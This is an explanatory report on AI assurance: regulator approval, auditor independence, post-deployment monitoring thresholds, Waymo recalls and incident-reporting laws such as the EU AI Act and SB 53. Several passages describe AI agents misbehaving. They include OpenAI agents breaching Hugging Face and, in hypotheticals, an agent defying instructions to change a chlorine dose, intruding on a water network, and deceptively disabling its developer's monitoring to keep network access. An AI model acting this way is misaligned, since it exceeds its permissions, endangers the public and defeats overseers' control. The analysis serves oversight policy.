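An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. The standard does overlap with the European draft management standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* lists an annex showing how the draft corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company would have less work to do.

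### Approval by a regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether most medical devices that carry significant risk may go on sale. For the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical data. The FDA's own staff review the evidence, and they can ask for more or refuse permission.

The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, most of them through an easier route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan can be cleared this way without a trial showing that patients do better. Before clearing a device, the FDA checks a specific claim about that product, which is more than the EU would require for the switching adviser, but it does not necessarily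 run its own tests.

Aviation regulators approve products before use, but under the FAA's system of delegation, Boeing pays the staff who examine its designs on the agency's behalf. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegating safety assessment to a manufacturer can fail. Its MCAS flight software could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both fatal crashes that sensor gave false readings. Late in development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail. Official inquiries found that key FAA engineers did not fully understand the more powerful version, and the FAA had delegated much of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing.

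In a 2020 investigation, the House of Representatives' transportation committee described a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure". Information also failed to reach the FAA, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot training group about MCAS. Assessors who were more independent would not have helped much if they had received the same misleading account.

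Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people who serve in these units and by prohibiting managers from interfering with their work. It kept delegation, probably unavoidably, because the FAA has too few staff who understand the product as well as its maker does. An AI regulator would face a similar shortage.

### Government institutes that cannot say no

AISI and its American counterpart, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often test frontier models before release. Both rely mainly on voluntary agreements with developers, and neither can approve a model or block its release.

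A government testing institute's influence depends on what developers do with its findings. After AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI decided what to change and when. An institute that doesn't grant approvals has no past approval to defend when a product turns out to be dangerous, which is an advantage over the FAA. But a company can truthfully say that a government institute tested its model, and customers may take that to mean the model passed.

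### Who chooses, who pays and who grants access

An assessor's independence depends largely on practical arrangements. An assessor who needs the company's next contract has a reason to be lenient, and one who sees only what the company provides may miss problems even if they are strict.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Can the assessor prevent use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU internal control | The provider assesses itself | The provider | Only the provider decides |
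| EU notified body | The provider, from a list of designated bodies | The provider | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 audit | The company | The company | No |
| FDA review | The FDA | Taxpayers, and companies through fees set under federal law | Yes |
| FAA delegation before the 2020 reforms | The manufacturer, under FAA rules | The manufacturer | The FAA keeps the final decision |
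| AISI and CAISI | The government | Taxpayers | No |

The best evidence that such arrangements change what assessors report comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where certain polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year randomised experiment on 473 plants.

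About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a separate team repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the repeat measurements showed it was above. The reforms made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the difference can't be explained by the reformed system attracting more honest people. Plants in the reformed group also reduced their pollution, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

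The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without central payment or repeat measurements. AI assessments are also harder to check. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, but no comparable measurement exists for whether a frontier model is safe to release. A second team could still rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests, and regulators could assign notified bodies to providers and pay them from a common fund. The AI Act instead lets providers choose any notified body designated for their type of system.

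Gujarat's auditors could enter the plants, but independent evaluators of frontier models usually need the developer's permission, and the terms vary. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and other signatories asked AI companies to promise not to sue people doing good-faith safety research or suspend their accounts. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see the model's written reasoning, which many outside testers never see, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report. Anthropic later reserved the right to redact or veto a METR review, but removed nothing. These arrangements don't prove that either report was distorted, but readers can't rule it out without knowing what changes the company asked for.

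Evaluators also rely on employees for anything a company has not written down, and a dispute at OpenAI has made that source look less secure. On 9 October 2026 the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides of the dispute.

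OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what they had shared. Korbak says the company told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' breach of Hugging Face. He says that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

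The public evidence does not settle which account is right, and each could be partly true. A researcher might sincerely believe an evaluator needs something that company policy forbids sharing. OpenAI may have good reasons for withholding details about former employees, but without those details outsiders can't judge whether the policy was clear or the company applied it fairly. METR had published a detailed report on the breach in late August, so the dismissals did not prevent that investigation, but they could make employees more guarded in the next one. The three researchers say they fear that communications about the dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

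On either account, it would help if the company and the evaluator agreed in writing, before an investigation began, on what staff may share and who decides doubtful cases. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company. These monitors could see more for themselves and would depend less on what employees feel free to tell them. But if OpenAI could choose and dismiss them, they would have much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors that Gujarat's factories hired.

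## Testing and monitoring after approval

An approval covers one version of a system, with the connections it had at the time and in the conditions the assessor considered. An airliner's design changes slowly enough for such an approval to stay useful for years, but AI software may change every few weeks, and one change can make a previously harmless fault harmful.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly classified themselves as blocking it, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, explains the fault. The feature was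 older than the release, so tests of earlier versions would not have revealed the problem.

Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes how an empty Waymo came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a lasting fix.

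New tools can create hazards even if the model and its surroundings stay the same. If the electricity company let its switching adviser operate breakers directly, the earlier tests of the adviser's plans would still be accurate, but the safety case depends on an engineer reading each plan first. Giving an agent access to another program may take only minutes, so changes like this are easy to make.

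### From the log to the return to service

To monitor the system continuously, the company would first set up a log that records, for each switching plan, the model version, the network data, the plan itself, the result of every check and what the engineer did. Sidhu and colleagues also propose keeping records of changes to permissions and safeguards, and of their approvals, so that investigators can tell a technical fault from a bad decision.

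The company then needs indicators that show whether the claims in its safety case still hold. It tolerates only one overload every 1,000 years, so it can't wait for overloads and has to measure things that go wrong more often.

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Response if it crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers catch nine out of ten bad plans | Share of deliberately planted bad plans that they catch | Have a second engineer read each plan |
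| The breaker database is correct | Mismatches between recorded positions and measured currents | Stop using the adviser on that part of the network |
| The adviser still suits the network | Share of plans that the simulation flags | Investigate, then restrict or withdraw the adviser |
| Staff can work without the adviser | Time taken in manual drills | Schedule more practice |

Before the adviser enters service, the company should set the thresholds and name the person who can act on them. Once the control room depends on the adviser, people will have reasons to explain away a bad reading.

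Crossing a threshold sets off an alarm and an investigation with a deadline. If staff can't explain the change in time, they limit the adviser to network layouts it still handles well, or withdraw it and use the written switching procedures. After a fix, they repeat the original tests and add the cases that caused the alarm. They then run the new version alongside the engineers for a while without acting on its plans. If it does well, it returns to one part of the network first, once someone who did not work on the fix approves.

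### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the adviser produces 200 plans a week and the simulation normally flags 2 percent of them, or four. New solar farms then change the flows on the network, and the true rate doubles to 4 percent, or eight a week. Because the weekly count varies by chance, an alert threshold low enough to detect the change quickly will also produce false alarms.

| Alarm if the simulation flags at least | Average time between false alarms at 2 percent | Average wait for an alarm at 4 percent |
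|---|---|---|
| 8 plans in a week | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 10 plans in a week | 2.6 years | 3.6 weeks |
| 12 plans in a week | 24 years | 9.3 weeks |

The middle row is probably the best choice here. During a wait of 3.6 weeks, the adviser would produce about 720 plans. Even if its rate of bad plans had risen tenfold, to one in 1,000, probably no more than one or two of them would be bad, and the simulation and the engineer would still check them. A controller that doses chlorine without such checks would need a lower threshold and a faster alarm, and its operator would have to accept the false alarms.

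A weekly threshold can miss slow drift. Suppose the counts over eight weeks are 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 8 and 9. No week reaches the threshold of ten, although the rate has clearly risen. A running total can detect the rise. Each week the company adds the new count, subtracts six (midway between the normal four and the worrying eight), and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. The total stays at zero for four weeks and then rises to 1, 4, 6 and 9. An alarm set at eight goes off in the eighth week.

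The alarm alone does not show whether the adviser is making worse plans or the simulation is out of date and flagging good ones. Either problem would weaken the safety case.

### Changes approved in advance

If every update needed a new review, makers might leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to authorise changes to medical devices in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device and, if the FDA authorises the plan, later make the changes in it without a new review.

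The plan describes each intended change and the protocol for making it, including where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how users will learn of the update. It also assesses the risks and benefits of each change on its own and of all the changes combined.

For example, a company might make software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is deteriorating. It could plan to retrain the software on data from more hospitals to reduce false alarms, provided the software still catches at least 95 percent of emergencies in a separate test set. Only a version that meets this threshold could go straight to hospitals, with the company keeping the test results on file. The plan would not cover a new use, such as deciding which patients may leave intensive care.

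The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plans are still uncommon, and perhaps a tenth of recent AI device clearances include one. One likely reason is that a maker has to predict what it will want to change before it has seen the device in wide use.

The FDA reviews the plan but leaves the maker to judge each update. If the maker uses the same test set every time, it will eventually choose a version that happens to suit that set, so the protocol should require fresh cases. The EU's exemption for planned changes to high-risk AI is weaker for systems like the switching adviser, because the provider approves its own plan. Neither arrangement deals with drift in a device whose software has not changed.

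### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how physician review decreases in three stages. A physician approves every prescription before it is issued for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

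If the physician finds no wrong prescriptions among the first 100 patients, the zero-failure upper bound on the error rate is about 3 percent, and it falls to about 0.6 percent if there are still none after 500. Those limits would be far too high for a blood thinner but seem reasonable for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly mild. The short list of permitted treatments therefore provides much of the protection.

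From the 101st patient onwards, a mistake can reach the patient before a physician sees it. Mistakes take even longer to find through the weekly sample. If 1 percent of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, the sample would include a wrong one about once every five weeks.

A large number of patients is a poor reason to relax review unless physicians have also had to correct few prescriptions. A good scheme would return to the previous stage of review if corrections became more common, and Utah can require this because it gave permission for the pilot.

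### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo restricted its own freeway driving twice in spring 2026, recalled its software and began to return to freeways in June. California took its cars off freeways in November. The table draws on Waymo's filing for the first recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026) and on press reports about the later events.

| Date in 2026 | Trigger | Response | Who decided |
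|---|---|---|---|
| April | In six incidents, cars passed closure signs and entered planned roadworks in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until operational changes were ready | Waymo's Field Safety Committee |
| 19 May | The day before, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again | Waymo's Field Safety Committee |
| 8 June | Review of these events | Recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update | Waymo's Safety Board |
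| 25 June | Software update and operational changes | Began to resume freeway driving | Waymo |
| 11 November | Three cars entered roadworks on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police holding back traffic on Interstate 280 | Barred Waymo from California freeways | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) |
| By 17 November | California's ban | Paused freeway rides nationwide | Waymo |
| 19 November | Closed-lane incidents, and a collision at an intersection with manual traffic control | Filed two recalls | Waymo |

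The DMV could act because Waymo needs its permit to operate in California. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV said the incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incursions. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its new corrections work. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV particularly wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

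The DMV has no authority outside California, so the nationwide pause was Waymo's decision. The pause affected all five areas where the company offered freeway rides, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

One of the November recalls concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent fix by the end of the month, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing it. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety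 Recalls On The Same Day*).

Waymo noticed the spring incidents and restricted its cars quickly, but it handled the return to service less well. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo was still offering freeway rides after the first eight. A limit agreed with the DMV in June, such as a maximum number of incursions per million freeway miles, might have forced a decision in October.

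Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, but a car driving at speed past road workers is a near miss, which crash statistics leave out. Waymo's low crash rate also excludes freeways, so it is little help in assessing these incidents.

The school bus fault also seems to have continued after the fix. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks after the first known event. It said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate, saying that most of the incidents it had identified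 came after the update, as Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Later updates may have worked, but citations are a poor measure of how often the fault occurs because they depend on someone seeing the car and reporting it. NHTSA has not reached a finding.

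Since 2026, California has had a faster way to restrict driverless cars. Emergency officials can send a company an electronic request for its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company that doesn't comply can have its permit restricted or suspended.

### How failures come to light

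Waymo had better data than anyone else, and its field monitoring picked up the first known school bus event in September 2025. But NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt for the agency's investigation the following month, and those reports drew on what members of the public had seen.

Automated monitors miss failures in general-purpose AI too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of cloud-service incidents. These were production incidents, meaning failures that cloud engineers have to fix, and many such incidents are outages or poor service rather than dangerous behaviour. Monitors can detect outages fairly easily, but they may well miss a larger share of harmful answers, which can resemble normal output.

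The 38.3 percent also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. A company can estimate how many went unnoticed if it has two independent ways of finding incidents. Suppose its monitors find 60, people report 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The monitors found 30 of the 50 that people reported, or 60 percent. If they also found 60 percent of all incidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80, so 20 went unnoticed. The estimate will be too low if people and monitors tend to find the same obvious cases, which is likely.

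Some harms are spread so thinly that neither the developer nor the operator can see them. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that finding these harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected. They also found no widely used system for collecting near misses involving AI, although older high-risk industries routinely use near misses to detect problems.

### Legal duties and voluntary monitoring

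Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical file. Operators must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A provider that finds its system no longer complies must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

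These duties start in December 2027 for the switching adviser. They do not specify an indicator, a threshold or a sampling frequency. The electricity company could lawfully choose to track how often the adviser is available and how satisfied engineers are with it, unless an authority read the plan and objected that neither measures safety.

Developers of general-purpose models already monitor voluntarily, often more intensively than Article 72 would require. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower programs that examine suspicious exchanges afterwards, and periodic reviews of stored logs. A developer can change such a system quickly when a new kind of misuse appears, which would be difficult if a law prescribed the details.

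When monitoring is voluntary, the developer chooses what to look for and can stop at any time. If monitoring shows that a profitable model has become less safe, the developer may be the only one who knows. The main advantage of a legal duty to monitor is that an authority can demand the plan and the records, then order a correction. The best arrangement would probably let developers choose their monitoring tools but require them to agree on thresholds with a body that can enforce them.

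### Cost, privacy and alert overload

Monitoring is expensive, and the fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. Sampling reduces these costs a great deal. Reviewing 200 switching plans every quarter, at 20 minutes each, would take an engineer about 67 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for the 30,000 plans tested before approval. A sample that small could reveal a serious deterioration, though it could not confirm that no more than one plan in 10,000 is bad. The simulation would still check every plan.

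Privacy is a more serious objection for chatbots than for switching software, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. Removing names helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which people were re-identified from supposedly anonymous data. A developer can keep totals for most conversations, store full records only around an alarm, and limit who may read them. Investigators may then lack the records they need when a harm takes months to appear. An electricity company's logs mostly describe equipment, but they also show how individual engineers perform, and staff will report mistakes less readily if managers use the logs to discipline them.

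Alert overload is the hardest of the three problems because dangerous events are rare. Suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations will produce about 100,000 alerts a day, too many for any team to read carefully, and fewer than one in 1,000 will be real.

A slower and more accurate program can check the alerts before people do. If it dismisses 99 percent of the false ones and keeps 90 percent of the real ones, people receive about 1,080 alerts a day, of which 81 are real. A large company can review that many. But the two programs together miss 19 of the 100 dangerous conversations, and the developer will learn about those only if it reads a random sample of the conversations the programs dismissed or if someone outside the company reports them.

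## How mandatory incident reporting works

A mandatory reporting rule obliges a company to tell an authority about certain failures, including ones it would rather keep quiet. The rule has to specify which events count, who must report them, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, what the report must contain, and who receives it. It may also protect people who report, require publication, and specify what the recipient must do next. A weakness in one part can undermine the others. For instance, a short deadline achieves little if the company never learns of the event.

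### One incident under the EU AI Act

Suppose the electricity company's switching adviser produces a bad plan, an engineer carries it out, and the overload destroys a transformer that will take a year to replace. The main EU rule for such a case is Article 73 of the AI Act, whose current wording appears in the European Commission's *Article 73*. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, here the electricity company itself, to report the incident. If another firm had supplied the adviser, the company would have to inform that firm, or report the incident itself if it could not reach the firm.

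The company must report as soon as it establishes that the adviser caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. In any case, it must report a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Two days is too short to find out why a plan was bad, so the company may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

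The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. The company must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not change the AI system in a way that could obscure the cause. The company should save a copy of the faulty version and its data before engineers retrain the model and return it to service.

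The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, and must notify the Commission immediately even if it takes none.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths*, but the requirements for systems like the adviser do not start until December 2027. A company could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report before then. Even after that date, Article 73 requires a provider with an equivalent reporting duty under other EU law to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Banks are in this position because they already report under DORA, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. If authorities treat NIS2 reports as equivalent too, the two-day limit will seldom apply to an electricity company. The company would instead send a NIS2 early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Those reports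 would arrive fast enough, but they might not mention the AI.

### Seven reporting rules

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
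| EU code for general-purpose models | Developers that have signed it and whose models pose systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent case, a suitable authority such as the police |
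| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| CIRCIA, not yet in force | Infrastructure operator that suffers the incident | Substantial cyber incident, or payment of a ransom | 72 hours from reasonably believing it occurred; 24 hours after paying | CISA |
| US medical-device rules | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Death, serious injury or, for manufacturers and importers, a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; 10 working days for hospitals | FDA, the manufacturer or both |
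| EU aviation rules | Pilots, mechanics, controllers and other staff, then their organisations | Listed events that endanger people or an aircraft, or could do so | 72 hours for the person, and 72 more for the organisation | The organisation, then the aviation authority |

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This applies even to providers that haven't signed the voluntary EU code, which sets the deadlines in days.

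The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) passed in 2022, after the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks raised fears that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*). CISA missed the October 2025 legal deadline for the act's final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

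CIRCIA will require reports from the operator that an agent attacks, while SB 53 requires them from the model's developer. Suppose an agent enters an American water company's control network on 1 March and raises the chlorine dose. The water company finds the intrusion on 5 March, so under CIRCIA it would have until 8 March to report. The developer hears about it from investigators on 20 March and, if the event counts under SB 53, has until 4 April to report. California's 24-hour limit for imminent danger also runs from the developer's discovery, so it would not start any earlier. Neither law requires the two companies to tell each other, so CISA and California could each have only part of the information for weeks.

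The two reports would also differ in content. A report under SB 53 covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. On CISA's voluntary form, which the agency revised in November 2026, the reporter indicates whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. A water company would probably report an intrusion by an AI agent simply as hacking.

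### Protection, publication and follow-up

Most of these rules give the reporting company some protection. CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests, preserves legal privilege and stops regulators from basing enforcement on a report's contents, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). SB 53 exempts reports from California's public records law. The Commission says that a developer's report about a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing.

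EU aviation law also protects individual employees. An employer may not punish a mechanic for an honest mistake revealed by a report, but wilful misconduct and severe disregard of obvious risks are not protected. An infrastructure rule should copy this, because the engineer who almost carried out a dangerous switching plan may be the only person who knows about it, and Article 73 itself does not protect engineers who report such near misses.

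The FDA publishes individual device reports in a searchable database, with patients' identities removed. California will publish much less. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out trade secrets and anything that would compromise a developer's cybersecurity. Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, the summary may have to be vague to avoid identifying them.

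The rules also differ in what happens after a report arrives. An airline that finds a safety risk must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days, and normally its final results within three months. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them on, but SB 53's reporting section does not require it to investigate, order a fix or warn anyone. The European Commission can ask for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions in November 2026 about how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed.

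### What falls inside the definitions

SB 53 defines four categories of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce. The second depends on the term "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

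| Key words in SB 53 | Hypothetical event that probably counts | Similar event that probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that leads to death or bodily injury | Thieves copy a model and use it to derail a train, injuring passengers | Thieves copy the model but have not used it yet |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An unsupervised agent's cyberattack destroys $2 billion of grid equipment | The same attack destroys $200 million of equipment |
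| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | An agent defies its instructions and changes a chlorine dose, and ten people need hospital treatment | Staff stop the agent a minute before the dose changes |
| "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | An agent doing routine work for its developer disables the monitoring to keep its access to a power company's network | An agent does this in a test designed to provoke deception |

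Only the fourth category can cover an event that harms nobody, and even then the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". The third category might not apply if a user had ordered the agent to poison the water, because the developer could say that nobody lost control of it. Ten casualties are also too few for the second category, so a deliberate attack might go unreported even though an accident with the same result would be reported.

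Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law. New York's RAISE Act would not have covered the breach either, because its final version adopts California's definition.

In the EU, an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms listed in the Act. Because the definition includes indirect harm, a bad plan from the switching adviser can count if an engineer carries it out, even though the adviser doesn't operate breakers itself.

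For infrastructure, the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". The destroyed transformer probably meets this test or, failing that, counts as serious harm to property. A six-hour citywide blackout probably does not meet it, because the power comes back. The blackout would still qualify if it led to another harm on the list, such as the death of a patient on a home ventilator. If the simulation reveals that the plan is bad before anyone acts on it, Article 73 requires no report. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised this.

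Article 73 would probably not cover the agent at the water company, because a general-purpose agent that nobody intended for the plant is unlikely to be a high-risk system there. The EU code partly fills that gap by giving signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights even if nobody has been harmed yet. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

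CIRCIA's proposed rule would require an operator to report any cyber incident that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, seriously affects safety, significantly disrupts operations, or gives an intruder access to its systems through a compromised supplier or service provider. This trigger is broader in that it would cover an incident affecting only the billing system, but narrower in that it would exclude a bad plan from the operator's own adviser, however much damage the plan did, because it involves no intrusion.

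### Where to set the trigger

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. Five called for escalation, two for an alert and three for no international response. The paper also compares the criteria with existing laws and concludes that most legal triggers apply only after harm that the developer may be unable to see. For example, a developer can observe its model helping someone with a weapon, but not what that person does next. The paper describes SB 53's first category slightly too broadly, because it cites a definition from the law's whistleblower provisions that also counts property damage. The reporting definition requires death or injury, which strengthens the paper's conclusion.

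One proposal for reporting the gravest dangers is modeled on a World Health Organization rule that members must report even a single case of smallpox. The equivalent events for AI would be a model helping with a chemical or biological weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of its model.

For ordinary infrastructure failures, the rule for when to report has to balance learning from incidents against paperwork. Suppose 500 electricity companies use advisers like the one in the control-room example, with the same error rate and the same two checks.

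| Event that triggers a report | Reports a year from all 500 companies |
|---|---|
| An overload | 1 every two years |
| A bad plan that the engineer missed | 50 |
| Any bad plan | 500 |
| Any plan that the simulation flags, including false alarms | About 100,000 |

With the narrowest trigger, an authority would wait years to see a pattern, while the broadest would produce too many false alarms for it to handle. The second, intermediate trigger looks best for a legal duty, because every reported case would involve the failure of one of the two barriers, and 50 reports a year are few enough to investigate. Companies could voluntarily share the bad plans that this trigger doesn't cover.

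Rules in other industries already require reports of near misses. A device manufacturer must report a malfunction that injured nobody if a repeat would probably cause serious injury, and aviation staff must report many events that could have endangered an aircraft. AI law has hardly begun to require such reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no duty to report near misses in the places it covered, which include the EU and have no frontier developer of their own. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30 percent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

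Small incidents with a common cause can also go unreported. If one supplier's faulty forecasting model causes a 20-minute power cut at each of 40 utilities, none of the cuts is likely to meet the EU definition, although together they reveal a serious defect. DORA addresses this by requiring banks to add up incidents that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues also favor its measurable thresholds, which include more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration over 24 hours, and costs above €100,000. A grid regulator could set similar thresholds for how many customers are cut off and for how long, which would be far easier to apply than "serious and irreversible".

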